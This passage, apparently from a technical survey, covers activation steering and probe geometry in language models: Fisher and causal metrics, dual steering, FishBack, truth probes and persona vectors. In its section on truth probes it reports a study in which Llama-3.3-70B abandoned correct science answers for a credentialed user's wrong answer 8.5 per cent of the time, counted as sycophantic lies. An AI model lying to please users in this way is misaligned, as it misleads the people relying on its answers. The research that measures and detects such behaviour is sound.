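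Suppose a token has probability 0.2 and a small step raises it by 0.02. The squared Fisher length of the step is the sum of (change)² / probability over all tokens, so this token contributes 0.0004/0.2 = 0.002. If the token is split into two interchangeable copies with half the probability each, each copy contributes 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, and the total is still 0.002. The token's contribution to the squared Euclidean distance between the probability lists falls from 0.0004 to 0.0002, although the split adds no information. The uniform covariance also changes, because the extra copy is counted as another token.

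*Information geometry and sufficient statistics* (2012) proves a related result, that the Fisher metric is, up to a constant factor, the only metric under which processing the outcomes, for instance by merging some of them or adding noise, never lengthens a step.

Chentsov's theorem concerns very small steps, and distances that agree for small steps can disagree for large ones. It also takes the set of outcomes as given. *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (2017) notes that some versions assume more invariance than is natural for exponential families, the class of distributions to which the softmax belongs. The theorem is about distributions, not activations. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) distinguishes the space of outputs, which has a privileged geometry, from the space of activations, which has none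 of its own.

### A vocabulary of three tokens

Let "mother" have the unembedding vector (1, 0), "friend" (0, 1) and "father" (0, 0), with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. The probe (1, 0) then reads the log odds of "mother" against "father". The Fisher matrix is

H = [[p₁(1 − p₁), −p₁p₂], [−p₁p₂, p₂(1 − p₂)]],

and converting the probe into a displacement with H⁻¹ gives a multiple of

(1, p₁/(p₁ + p₃)).

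At uniform probabilities this is (1, 0.5). At probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 it is about (1, 0.95). The Euclidean conversion gives (1, 0) in both cases.

The second coordinate keeps the probability of "friend" from falling as the score of "mother" rises. A higher score for "mother" increases the softmax total, which lowers the probability of every other word unless its own score rises enough to offset this. The Fisher direction raises the score of "friend" by exactly the probability-weighted average of the changes in all the scores, so to first order the probability of "friend" doesn't change and only that of "father" falls. The more probable "mother" already is, the more its score contributes to that average, and the more the score of "friend" has to rise.

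The table lists larger steps. Starting from uniform probabilities, each displacement makes "mother" three times as probable as "father".

| Method | Displacement | "mother" | "friend" | "father" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | (1.10, 0) | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Fisher metric at the starting point, kept fixed | (1.10, 0.55) | 52% | 30% | 17% |
| Fisher metric updated along the way | (1.10, 0.69) | 50% | 33% | 17% |

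The Euclidean step keeps the odds between "friend" and "father" at 1 to 1 but reduces the probability of "friend" by two fifths. The updated Fisher step keeps the probability of "friend" the same but changes those odds to 2 to 1. We can't tell from this example which step is right until we decide whether off-target behaviour means odds or probabilities.

### The causal inner product as the Fisher metric at one point

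When λ = 0, every token's score is 0 and the softmax gives every token the same probability. The covariance of the unembedding vectors under those probabilities is the plain average over the vocabulary, so

H(0) = Cov(γ).

The causal inner product assigns this same matrix, Cov(γ), to context embeddings. Its steering direction, Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄, is therefore the Fisher direction H(0)⁻¹γ̄ for the same probe, and the middle row of the table is causal steering. The causal inner product, as computed from the vocabulary, is thus the Fisher metric at λ = 0. This reference point doesn't depend on coordinates, because every reparametrisation keeps it in place. However, it corresponds to a uniform prediction over the vocabulary, which a trained language model almost never makes.

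The Fisher metric fixes the relative lengths that causal separability leaves free, but it does so separately for each context. In the example with "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", the odds of "queen" against "king" always equal those of "reine" against "roi", because the vectors form a parallelogram. If these four words are the whole vocabulary, sex and language are independent in every context, so the two concepts are orthogonal under every H(λ)⁻¹ and only their lengths vary. The two word weightings compared earlier, equal and 90 per cent English, give the Fisher metric in two different contexts.

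### Dual steering

Park and colleagues build a steering method on this geometry. Each context embedding λ has a dual coordinate φ(λ) = E[γ | λ], the average unembedding vector that the model predicts. A probe β can be added to φ without a type mismatch, since both live in the space of unembedding vectors. Dual steering moves along the path

φ(λₜ) = φ(λ₀) + tβ.

In the three-token example φ is simply (p₁, p₂), so adding (t, 0) raises "mother", holds "friend" and takes the difference from "father".

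The theorem is that if an embedding has the smallest KL divergence from the original among all embeddings with the same probe reading, it lies on the dual path. The proof uses the derivative of the divergence, which is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀). At the minimum, this difference has a zero dot product with every displacement that preserves the probe reading, because otherwise a small displacement of that kind would reduce the divergence further. The difference must therefore be a multiple of β.

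A second part of the result is that, under two assumptions, the same embedding also minimises the change in off-target behaviour. The first assumption is that a logistic function of the probe's reading gives the concept's probability exactly at every embedding. The second is that the distribution factorises, so that within a context the odds of "mother" against "father" equal the odds of "aunt" against "uncle", while neutral words such as "friend" lie outside the pairs. The total divergence then splits into a part for the concept, which the probe reading fixes, and a part for everything else.

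In practice, the algorithm takes many small steps. At each one it solves

(Cov[γ | λ] + αI) v = β

for v, and moves a fixed distance along v. The term αI is there because φ can't leave the region spanned by averages of unembedding vectors. If nearly all the probability is on "father" and "uncle", the covariance contains almost no variation in the direction from "father" to "mother", and without αI the equation has no usable solution. Park and colleagues report that this happens frequently.

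They tested the method on the final layer of Gemma-3-4B, with contexts from web text and four concepts: three verb endings and English⇒French. They also used MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions to images, where a caption defines a softmax distribution over images. For each method they recorded the total probability on the concept's pairs, the divergence between off-target distributions and the change in off-target rankings. Dual steering did better on all three measures. For a prompt ending "to build and", Euclidean steering towards third-person verbs moved probability to the word "to", while dual steering moved it from "maintain" to "maintains". When they steered the caption "a photo of one cat" towards dogs, the Euclidean path temporarily made an image of a cat with a dog the most probable.

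The choice of probe complicates this result. One of the two probes is the difference between mean context embeddings, a displacement that needs no conversion. With it, Euclidean steering often limited both the change in the pairs' total probability and the off-target divergence, though rankings still changed. Dual steering with this vector treats a displacement as a probe, so its outcome depends on the coordinates. The other probe, the difference between mean values of φ, transforms as a probe should and gives the cleaner comparison.

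The exactness assumption also fails. At the same probe reading, embeddings on the dual path usually gave the concept a lower probability than natural contexts did. Dual steering still preserved off-target behaviour better in these experiments, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

Park and colleagues criticize their earlier work because causal steering can change probabilities even when it holds the logit differences for other concepts fixed. In the Euclidean row of the table, for example, "friend" becomes less probable while its odds against "father" stay the same.

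### Carrying the metric back to earlier layers

Researchers usually steer well before the final layer. Let h be an activation at an earlier layer, f the function that the remaining layers compute, so that λ = f(h), and J the matrix of derivatives of f at h. A small displacement δ at the earlier layer moves the final vector by about Jδ, and the KL divergence is about ½ δᵀGδ, with

G = JᵀHJ.

The Fisher metric on the final layer can be pulled back to an earlier layer through the Jacobian J, which gives a metric G on the earlier layer. A probe β on the final layer becomes q = Jᵀβ on the earlier one, and the smallest displacement, measured by G, that raises the probe's reading by a given amount is a multiple of G⁻¹q. If we stretch the activations along one direction and compensate in the next layer, J changes to match, so lengths and angles under G stay the same, while plain cosines can change.

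The approximation is accurate for small enough steps. Picozzi compared ½ δᵀGδ with the measured divergence in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

Wang and colleagues computed G exactly for GPT-2 Small and found that it is far from a multiple of the identity. The closest such multiple had a relative error of more than 97 per cent at every layer they measured. Most displacements barely change the next-token distribution, and a few directions account for most of the effect.

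The FishBack method recomputes the direction as it steers, although the 8-billion-parameter versions keep J fixed to save computation. The experiments use three verb endings and compare methods at matched concept probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table gives the median ratio of each alternative's off-target divergence to FishBack's, so values above 1 favour FishBack. The figures for the larger models cover only early and middle layers.

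| Alternative | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA (difference of class means) | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| ActAdd (difference between two prompts) | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| FishBack with the Euclidean metric | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best existing method, chosen case by case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

Across the five existing methods tested, the medians run from 1.4 to 6.5 on GPT-2 Small and from 1.8 to 3.6 on the larger models. The Euclidean row best isolates the effect of the metric, because that version uses the same q and procedure. On GPT-2 Small, replacing the metric accounts for a factor of 1.3, so much of the advantage over ActAdd must come from something else, such as a poor estimate of the direction in ActAdd.

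Each ratio also covers only cases where both methods reached the target. ActAdd reached 13 per cent of targets at the earliest GPT-2 layer. On Qwen3-8B the Euclidean version reached 23 to 36 per cent and FishBack 68 to 75 per cent, so the 2.45 ratio covers only a minority of cases.

The advantage mostly disappears about three quarters of the way through the larger models, where only 1 of 18 comparisons remained statistically significant on Llama-3-8B and 2 of 18 on Qwen3-8B. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a flatter metric at those layers, where equal steps in different directions change the output distribution by more similar amounts. In GPT-2 Small, the metric stays very uneven throughout, and all 18 comparisons at the deepest layer were significant. Picozzi also found the largest gains at early and middle layers, in 11 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. There, the measured ratio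 of Euclidean to Fisher side effects was a median of 0.967 times the ratio he had predicted before intervening.

The derivative J matters as well as H. When Wang and colleagues applied the final-layer matrix H directly at earlier layers, off-target divergence rose at every layer of GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-8B, by median factors of 1.35 to 3.56. On Llama-3-8B, too few cases reached the targets to draw a firm conclusion.

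### Taking the geometry from activations instead

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, want intermediate steps to resemble what the model would naturally produce, rather than minimal change. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curve was a loop for weekdays and an open line for ages. They fitted a second curve to the output distributions.

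Distances along the two curves agreed closely, with correlations of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations correlated less well, at 0.89, 0.53, 0.71 and 0.36 in the same order. Steering from one day to another along the curve moved probability through the days in between. Steering in a straight line made the probability jump, and sometimes gave unrelated tokens more probability than any day. By one measure, the curved paths were on average 2.8 times closer to the model's natural outputs than the straight paths.

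Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards from the output, searching for activations that would make it follow its own curve. The search did not use the activation curve. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weaker for ages, with an R² of 0.47 compared with 0.24 for a straight line.

They present the three approaches as three metrics: a flat metric, one based on the density of activations, and a pullback metric. Their density metric is the identity matrix multiplied by a number that is small where activations are common and large where they are rare. This scaling changes lengths, and therefore the shortest path between two points, but it doesn't change the angles at any point. The cosine between two concept directions at an activation is therefore the same under this metric as under the Euclidean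 one.

"Natural" and "minimal" can conflict. Halfway along a dual path between an output concentrated on Monday and one concentrated on Thursday, Monday and Thursday each have about half the probability. Wurgaft and colleagues would count that mixture as unnatural, because the model's own answers spread their remaining probability over neighbouring days. Their tasks suit the curved approach because the concepts have a known order and the answers name them directly. Wurgaft and colleagues leave refusal and sycophancy to future work, and it isn't obvious what the curve for either would be.

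### Which outputs, which divergence, which input

Choosing to measure steps by their effect on the output still leaves several decisions to the analyst.

**Outputs.** All the metrics above use only the next token, so a displacement that changes the tenth word of an answer but not the first has length zero. Researchers also group outputs differently. Wang and colleagues score side effects by removing the concept's tokens and rescaling the rest to sum to 1. In the three-token example, that leaves only "friend", whose rescaled probability is always 1, so every displacement scores zero. Park and colleagues treat "mother" and "father" as one group and "friend" as another, and by their measure the Euclidean step has a side effect. Wurgaft and colleagues keep the days of the week and merge all other tokens. Merging tokens can shorten a step but never lengthen it, so these choices give different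 metrics for the same model.

The KL divergence is nearly the same in both directions for small steps but differs for large ones. Dual steering minimises the divergence from the original distribution to the new one, which keeps "friend" at 33 per cent in the example. Minimising it in the reverse direction, with "mother" still required to be three times as probable as "father", raises "friend" to 36 per cent. The direction also affects blends such as the midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog", where MetaCLIP-2 gives a mixture of black dogs and white dogs with one direction and favours black-and-white dogs with the other.

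Using an output metric may matter more than which one is used. In *Prompt Geometry*, Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) took 200 messages to a fictional bank's chatbot and made 50 variants of each by replacing one token. They tested how well various distances between prompts ranked the resulting changes in the next-token distribution. On Qwen3-0.6B, Euclidean distance between the prompts' embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.21 with the measured change. The length of the straight line between two prompts had a correlation of 0.84 under the pullback Fisher metric and 0.81 under the pullback of the Euclidean metric on probabilities. The change was measured as a KL divergence, which favours the Fisher metric.

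The same experiment shows how quickly the metric changes with the input. In GPT-2 Small, the Fisher length of a one-token replacement was about four times as large near the midpoint between the prompts as at either end. When evaluated only at the original message, the Fisher metric ranked the message's variants barely better than Euclidean distance did on Qwen3-0.6B, with correlations of 0.218 and 0.214. The difference was larger on GPT-2 Small, at 0.354 and 0.064. Cavanagh and colleagues needed to evaluate the metric between the prompts to get the high correlations, which takes more compute than running the model on both prompts and comparing the outputs.

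An analyst who wants one direction for many prompts has to average the metric over prompts. Picozzi learned steering updates for truthfulness and against sycophancy from four training prompts, using a Fisher metric averaged over four other reference prompts. In all 24 settings, the updates had the intended effect, on average, on eight unseen prompts. On continuations of the reference prompts, they caused at most half as much disturbance as updates that used the training prompts' own metric. This shows the benefit of choosing the right prompts to average over, but Picozzi measured it only on the prompts he had chosen.

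If a model's predictions match token frequencies on average, the frequency-weighted covariance of the unembedding vectors equals the average of the Fisher metric H(λ) over contexts plus the covariance of φ(λ) across contexts. Weighting by frequency therefore combines the average effect of a step with how much predictions vary across contexts.

### What regularisation brings back

Where the model is confident, H is nearly zero in most directions, so inverting it would produce very large steps. Dual steering and FishBack both add αI to H before inverting it. Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue η, the conversion from probe to displacement then multiplies by 1/(η + α). This factor is close to the Fisher conversion's 1/η when η is much larger than α. In directions where η is much smaller than α, the factor is close to 1/α, so the conversion is approximately Euclidean, scaling all these directions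 by the same amount.

In the three-token example, the regularised direction is (1, r), where r = p₁p₂ / (p₂(1 − p₂) + α). The table uses α = 0.005, as in Park and colleagues' experiments.

| Probabilities of "mother", "friend", "father" | Fisher | Fisher with αI | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | (1, 0.50) | (1, 0.49) | (1, 0) |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | (1, 0.95) | (1, 0.86) | (1, 0) |
| 0.998, 0.001, 0.001 | (1, 1.00) | (1, 0.17) | (1, 0) |
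| 0.99998, 0.00001, 0.00001 | (1, 1.00) | (1, 0.00) | (1, 0) |

As the model grows more confident, the regularised direction moves from the Fisher direction to the Euclidean one. How soon this happens in a real model depends on the scale of its unembedding vectors. Park and colleagues report the size of the covariance matrix along a steering path. At the start of that path, the squared entries of the matrix sum to about 0.04, while those of the added term αI sum to at least 0.05 in a space of 2,000 or more dimensions. The added term is therefore a substantial correction there, although the covariance is concentrated in far fewer directions.

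The same effect may explain why H did so badly at earlier layers. On the 8-billion-parameter models, Wang and colleagues computed H from the 1,000 most probable tokens, so H has at most 999 nonzero eigenvalues in 4,096 dimensions. In the other 3,097 or more dimensions, the conversion is entirely Euclidean. At early and middle layers, the converted direction had a cosine of about 0.95 with the unconverted probe. On GPT-2 Small, they used 5,000 tokens for 768 dimensions, and the cosines were lower, between 0.32 and 0.84.

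FishBack also reintroduces the Euclidean metric when it adjusts the regularised direction. That direction sometimes made too little progress on the concept, so Wang and colleagues set its cosine with q by hand, to 0.3 on GPT-2 Small and 0.5 on the larger models. They do this by adding a multiple of q to the activation, which treats the probe as a displacement, as the methods they criticise do. The direction they apply is therefore a compromise between the two metrics, not the optimum in their theorem.

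How much the regularising term αI weakens the claim of coordinate independence depends on where it is applied. Wang and colleagues set α to the median positive eigenvalue of G, so the term adjusts when all activations are rescaled uniformly. Rotations leave the identity matrix unchanged. RMSNorm permits only rotations and uniform rescalings in the residual stream, so the regularised direction there is the same in every equivalent version of the model. At the softmax, activations can be stretched by different amounts in different directions, so the regularised direction can differ between equivalent versions. Park and colleagues use a constant α, which doesn't adjust even to a uniform rescaling.

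Picozzi writes the added term as αR, where R is a reference metric. When he changed the coordinates and transformed R along with them, the steering direction agreed with the original to within 10⁻¹². When he reset R to the identity in the new coordinates, the direction changed substantially. R has the most influence in directions where G is nearly zero, and displacements that differ only in those directions have nearly the same effect on the next token. The inverse covariance of the activations would also work as R, since it transforms correctly. The next-token distribution at that context gives almost no reason to choose one reference metric over the other.

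## Truthfulness and persona directions under different metrics

Most tests of the metrics above use grammar, languages and word categories. Claims about a model's values usually concern broader concepts, such as truthfulness or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which researchers look for in the middle layers. The metric matters there too, because truth probes that look unrelated under the Euclidean inner product can give almost identical readings, and two directions at right angles can still interact when a researcher intervenes on one of them.

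### Mass-mean probes for truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a truth direction in three LLaMA-2 models, using simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." They first swapped activations between prompts with true and false statements to find which activations affected whether the model labelled a statement true. One influential group was at the punctuation ending the statement, so they extracted activations there.

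Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probe uses δ, the mean activation on true statements minus the mean on false ones. The plain version computes δ·x for an activation x. The corrected version computes δᵀΣ⁻¹x, where Σ is the covariance within the true and false groups. This is the LDA probe described earlier. The correction suits only data with the same covariance, so they used it only on held-out statements from the training dataset and used the plain probe on every other dataset.

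In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, mass-mean probes generalised about as well as probes fitted by logistic regression, a standard method, but they did worse in the 7-billion-parameter model. In the larger models, probes that Marks and Tegmark fitted to comparisons of two numbers classified statements about the meaning of Spanish words with over 95 per cent accuracy, whichever method they used.

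The methods differed much more in the intervention experiments. Marks and Tegmark had the model label statements about Spanish words as true or false. They added the direction to the activations of false statements or subtracted it from those of true ones. A score of 0 means the intervention had no effect, and 1 means the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it labeled true ones true, or labeled true statements false as confidently as it labeled false ones false. Each cell gives the score for false statements, then the score for true ones.

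| Text used to find the direction | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, mean difference | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
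| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the two groups' means, if both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance. The table therefore roughly compares adding Σ⁻¹δ as a vector with adding δ itself. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding δ has a far larger effect.

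Part of that gap may come from the lengths of the vectors. Marks and Tegmark scaled each probe's vector so that adding it to the average false statement's activation raised the probe's output to its value for the average true statement. For a probe w, the scaled vector is the Euclidean projection of the mean difference δ onto w, and its length is that of δ times the cosine between them. If the cosine were 0.3, the logistic-regression vector would be less than a third as long as δ. Adding Σw instead of w would show how much of the gap comes from using a probe as a displacement without converting it.

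The last row comes from text that makes no factual claims and ends in either the most likely word or the hundredth most likely. Probes fitted to this text classified truth poorly, on some datasets worse than chance. But in the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean difference from this text changed the labels more than the mean difference from both kinds of number comparisons did. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because true statements about Spanish words also tend to be probable text (the correlation is 0.95). A vector can therefore change whether a model calls statements true without representing truth.

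### One truth direction or several

Truth directions from different datasets do not always align. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separates true from false statements about cities is opposite to the direction for their negations in early layers, roughly perpendicular to it a little later, and finally the same. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model represents both truth and close association, such as that between Beijing and China, which correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

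Suppose truth lies on the first axis and association on the second. The two mean differences are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular, yet the probe (1, 0) correctly separates true from false statements in both datasets. Two datasets can therefore have perpendicular mean differences and still share a truth direction. Fitting a probe to both datasets cancels the association, and this improved generalisation to other negated statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation.

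In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation of why a model would learn a truth direction. In their training data, true statements tend to appear with other true statements, so telling true from false helps to predict the text that follows. A one-layer transformer trained on this data first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true from false linearly.

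Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested how far truth probes generalise in Llama-3.3-70B. They used statements whose truth was a matter of definition, observation, logic, fiction or ethics. They also built a dataset of sycophantic lies. The model answered a science question, then answered it again after a user with impressive credentials had endorsed a particular answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer, which happened 8.5 per cent of the time.

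Probes fitted to any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four. On sycophantic lies, their AUROC (the probability of ranking a random honest example above a random dishonest one) was about 0.55, where chance is 0.5. They did no better when a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements broke the instruction. But a single probe fitted to all the datasets together did well on every one. As in the two-axis example, two datasets can share a direction even when probes transfer poorly between them.

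### A whitened cosine between truth probes

Ying and colleagues then asked whether the angle between two probes predicts how well one works on the other's data. They compared the ordinary cosine with a whitened one,

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B),

where Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. Since probes belong to the dual space, this cosine corresponds to the inverse-covariance metric on displacements. It accounted for 98 per cent of the variance in AUROC across pairs of datasets, while the ordinary cosine accounted for 56 per cent. In simulations the ordinary cosine sometimes accounted for as little as 1 per cent, while the whitened cosine always accounted for at least 95.

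Like a cosine under the causal inner product, the whitened cosine is a correlation, here between the two probes' readings on the test data. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. The probes (1, 5) and (1, −5) point in nearly opposite directions, with a Euclidean cosine of −0.92, but their readings have a correlation of 0.995, so they would classify almost every statement the same way. Ying and colleagues estimate that their activations effectively vary along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, so two probes can differ in many directions that barely affect their readings.

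Part of the nearly linear relationship, which they leave for future theory, follows from the definition of the whitened cosine. If w_A is the first probe and w_B is the LDA probe for the test data, w_AᵀΣw_B is proportional to w_A·δ, the gap between the first probe's average readings on true and false statements. Dividing this gap by the standard deviation of the first probe's readings standardises it, and when the readings are Gaussian, the standardised gap determines the AUROC. The whitened cosine therefore measures almost the same thing as transfer. It also requires a probe fitted to the test labels, so it is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it.

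Even so, the result undermines the common inference that models have no general notion of truth because their truth directions are nearly orthogonal across tasks. Azizian and colleagues reported this near-orthogonality in 2025, and others have drawn the inference from such findings. In the data of Ying and colleagues, most Euclidean cosines were also close to zero, even between datasets where probes transferred almost perfectly. For example, a probe fitted to definitions separated true from false observations with an AUROC of 0.99.

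The choice of penalty can also affect the results. Ying and colleagues found that probes fitted to other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies better in base models than in models further trained to act as assistants. With this training, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.74 to 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter one. They suggest that the training moves the model's representation of sycophantic lying away from those of other kinds of falsehood. In two Qwen models, however, the corresponding drop in alignment appeared only when they raised the strength of the probe's penalty from 0.0001 to 1. Such a penalty depends on the metric, so the Qwen evidence depends partly on a setting the analyst chose.

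Ying and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B with probes for particular kinds of truth and with a probe for truth in general. They measured the log odds of a correct answer against a wrong one on 1,024 factual questions. The specific directions raised the log odds by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered them by 0.07. These changes are small, about 5 and 7 per cent of the odds. Ying and colleagues suggest that general truth directions may be useful for monitoring but not for steering, because the model may not use them. But for both kinds of direction, they added probe coefficients to the model as if they were displacements. Converting the coefficients with Σ first would test more fairly whether the model uses the general direction.

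Their erasure experiments don't have this problem, because LEACE gives equivalent results in any basis. After they erased one kind of truth, new probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on the kind of truth they were trained on. Some of these probes transferred to some datasets but not others, which suggests that different kinds of truth share some directions but not all.

### Other comparisons of metrics

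In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng compared Euclidean and whitened truthfulness directions in LLaMA-2. For each of six questions, they took the difference between the activations for a correct and an incorrect answer and divided it by its length, then added up the results. They measured length with the ordinary dot product for the Euclidean direction, and with the covariance of the unembedding vectors, as in the causal inner product, for the whitened one. The two directions were nearly the same, and both were close to the plain mean difference. The same was true of directions for utility (which of two scenarios is more pleasant).

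This agreement is weak evidence that the metric doesn't matter. In their formula, the metric affects only how much weight each difference gets in the sum. If all six differences have similar lengths under both metrics, the result barely changes. Nguyen and Leng also found that the unembedding vectors of LLaMA-2 vary by similar amounts in most directions, so whitening has little effect on them. Gemma would be a harder test because its Euclidean and causal cosines differ.

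*Curveball Steering* (2026) tests whether activation space is flat for concepts such as corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. It compares the straight-line distance between two activations with the shortest path along a curved surface fitted to the data. The curved path was much longer in many regions. Because the method measures small steps along the surface with the Euclidean inner product, this is evidence that activations lie on a curved surface, not that another inner product should define angles at a point.

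Researchers have run fewer tests of output-based metrics on concepts like truthfulness and personas. Picozzi applied a Fisher metric to truthfulness and sycophancy, but Wang and colleagues tested FishBack on verb endings.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a displacement for a character trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it starts from a plain-language description of the trait and takes the difference between the mean activations of two contrasting groups of responses. Adding the vector strengthens the trait, and subtracting it suppresses it. Neither operation needs an inner product, but monitoring the trait with a dot product does, because the dot product turns the displacement into a probe.

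Cosines between persona vectors only roughly predict the side effects of steering. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.60 between the vectors for "nervous" and "careless". Steering towards "nervous" raised the score for "careless" by 18 per cent of the main effect. If the "careless" vector were also the right probe for carelessness, and the two vectors were equally long, the side effect would have been 60 per cent. The cosine predicted the right sign, but a size more than three times too large. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), a regression on the vectors of 32 traits reached rank correlations of only about 0.6, and the paper recommends using geometry as a secondary check.

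The angle between two trait directions also depends on the layer. *ORBIT* (2026) found that the same pair could be nearly orthogonal at one layer and strongly opposed at another.

A common remedy for interference is to make the vectors orthogonal. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) includes a version that removes from the second vector its component along the first. The result depends on the metric, as with erasure, and also on which vector comes first.

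Orthogonalising can also make a vector less effective. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) studied the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits, and found that making all the trait directions orthogonal substantially weakened steering. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, applied partial and complete orthogonalisation to Big Five vectors from two model families and concluded that the directions depend substantially on one another.

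### Are steering vectors identifiable?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that behavioural evidence cannot single out one vector as the representation of a trait. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the output scores with respect to an activation. Adding a small vector v to the activation changes the scores by about Jv. If the null space of J contains a nonzero vector v₀, then Jv₀ = 0 and J(v + cv₀) = Jv for every scalar c, so infinitely many vectors have the same first-order effect as v.

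This argument is sound and uses no inner product. Under the Fisher metric pulled back from the output, v₀ has length zero. The argument's practical importance depends on the size of the null space. The final RMSNorm guarantees at least one null direction for each prompt, because it cancels any change in the size of the last activation. But that direction varies with the prompt, and a vector that steers as well as v on every prompt would have to differ from v by a vector in every prompt's null space.

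Instead of computing J, Venkatesh and Kurapath collected activations from 200 prompts and counted the directions along which these varied appreciably. They found 57 to 63 of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B, and treated the remaining directions as the null space. However, the covariance of activations does not show which directions the output responds to. If each prompt supplied one activation, the count could not have exceeded 199 even in a model whose output responded to every direction. They acknowledge that they did not verify the link between these low-variance directions and the null space.

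They then tested five traits in both models: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait they subtracted mean activations over 50 pairs of contrasting prompts to get a vector v, added it at a middle layer and scored the resulting text with automatic classifiers. They compared v with two kinds of alternative:

- v plus a random vector orthogonal to it;
- the first principal component of the activations from the same prompts.

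They measured the difference in effect with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible.

| Comparison with v | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random vectors added: average d over the five traits | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Fifty random vectors added: range of the trait averages | 0.08 to 0.27 | 0.10 to 0.29 |
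| Principal component: cosine with v | −0.54 to 0.32 | −0.32 to 0.27 |
| Principal component: largest d, ignoring sign | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The two vectors for sentiment in Llama had a cosine of −0.54, but their effects differed by only 0.19. Venkatesh and Kurapath do not dispute that steering works, but they conclude that steering vectors are "fundamentally non-identifiable" and that successful steering cannot show which direction represents a trait.

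Adding random vectors to v is a weak test of this conclusion. The random vectors are orthogonal to v under the Euclidean inner product, but they need not be in the null space of J. The altered vector still contains all of v, so the test doesn't show that an orthogonal vector can replace v. In the main experiments the random vectors have length 1, and the paper doesn't give the length of v. If v were 10 units long, adding a random vector would turn it by less than 6 degrees, so a small effect would be unsurprising.

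A supplementary test added random vectors as long as v and measured how far the output scores moved. If most of the space were null, these vectors should have had little effect. In Qwen, they moved the scores 85 to 105 per cent as far as v did, and in Llama 54 to 84 per cent. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that these movements were smaller than the distance between the outputs for v and for a random vector used in its place. But that distance combines the effects of two vectors. If they move the scores in unrelated directions, it should be about √(a² + b²), where a and b are their separate effects. This formula reproduces all ten published distances to within 15 per cent, so the comparison gives no sign that the orthogonal vectors have unusually little effect.

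Principal components depend on the metric, as Yao and colleagues note, so the principal-component test could have produced a different second vector under another metric. A principal component also has no natural sign, so unless the analyst fixes one, a cosine of −0.54 could just as well be 0.54. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that directions of maximum variance did not work for steering. If that holds here, similar scores might mean that neither vector had much effect. A useful control would be a random vector of the same length used alone, as in *Steering the Language Axis* (2026).

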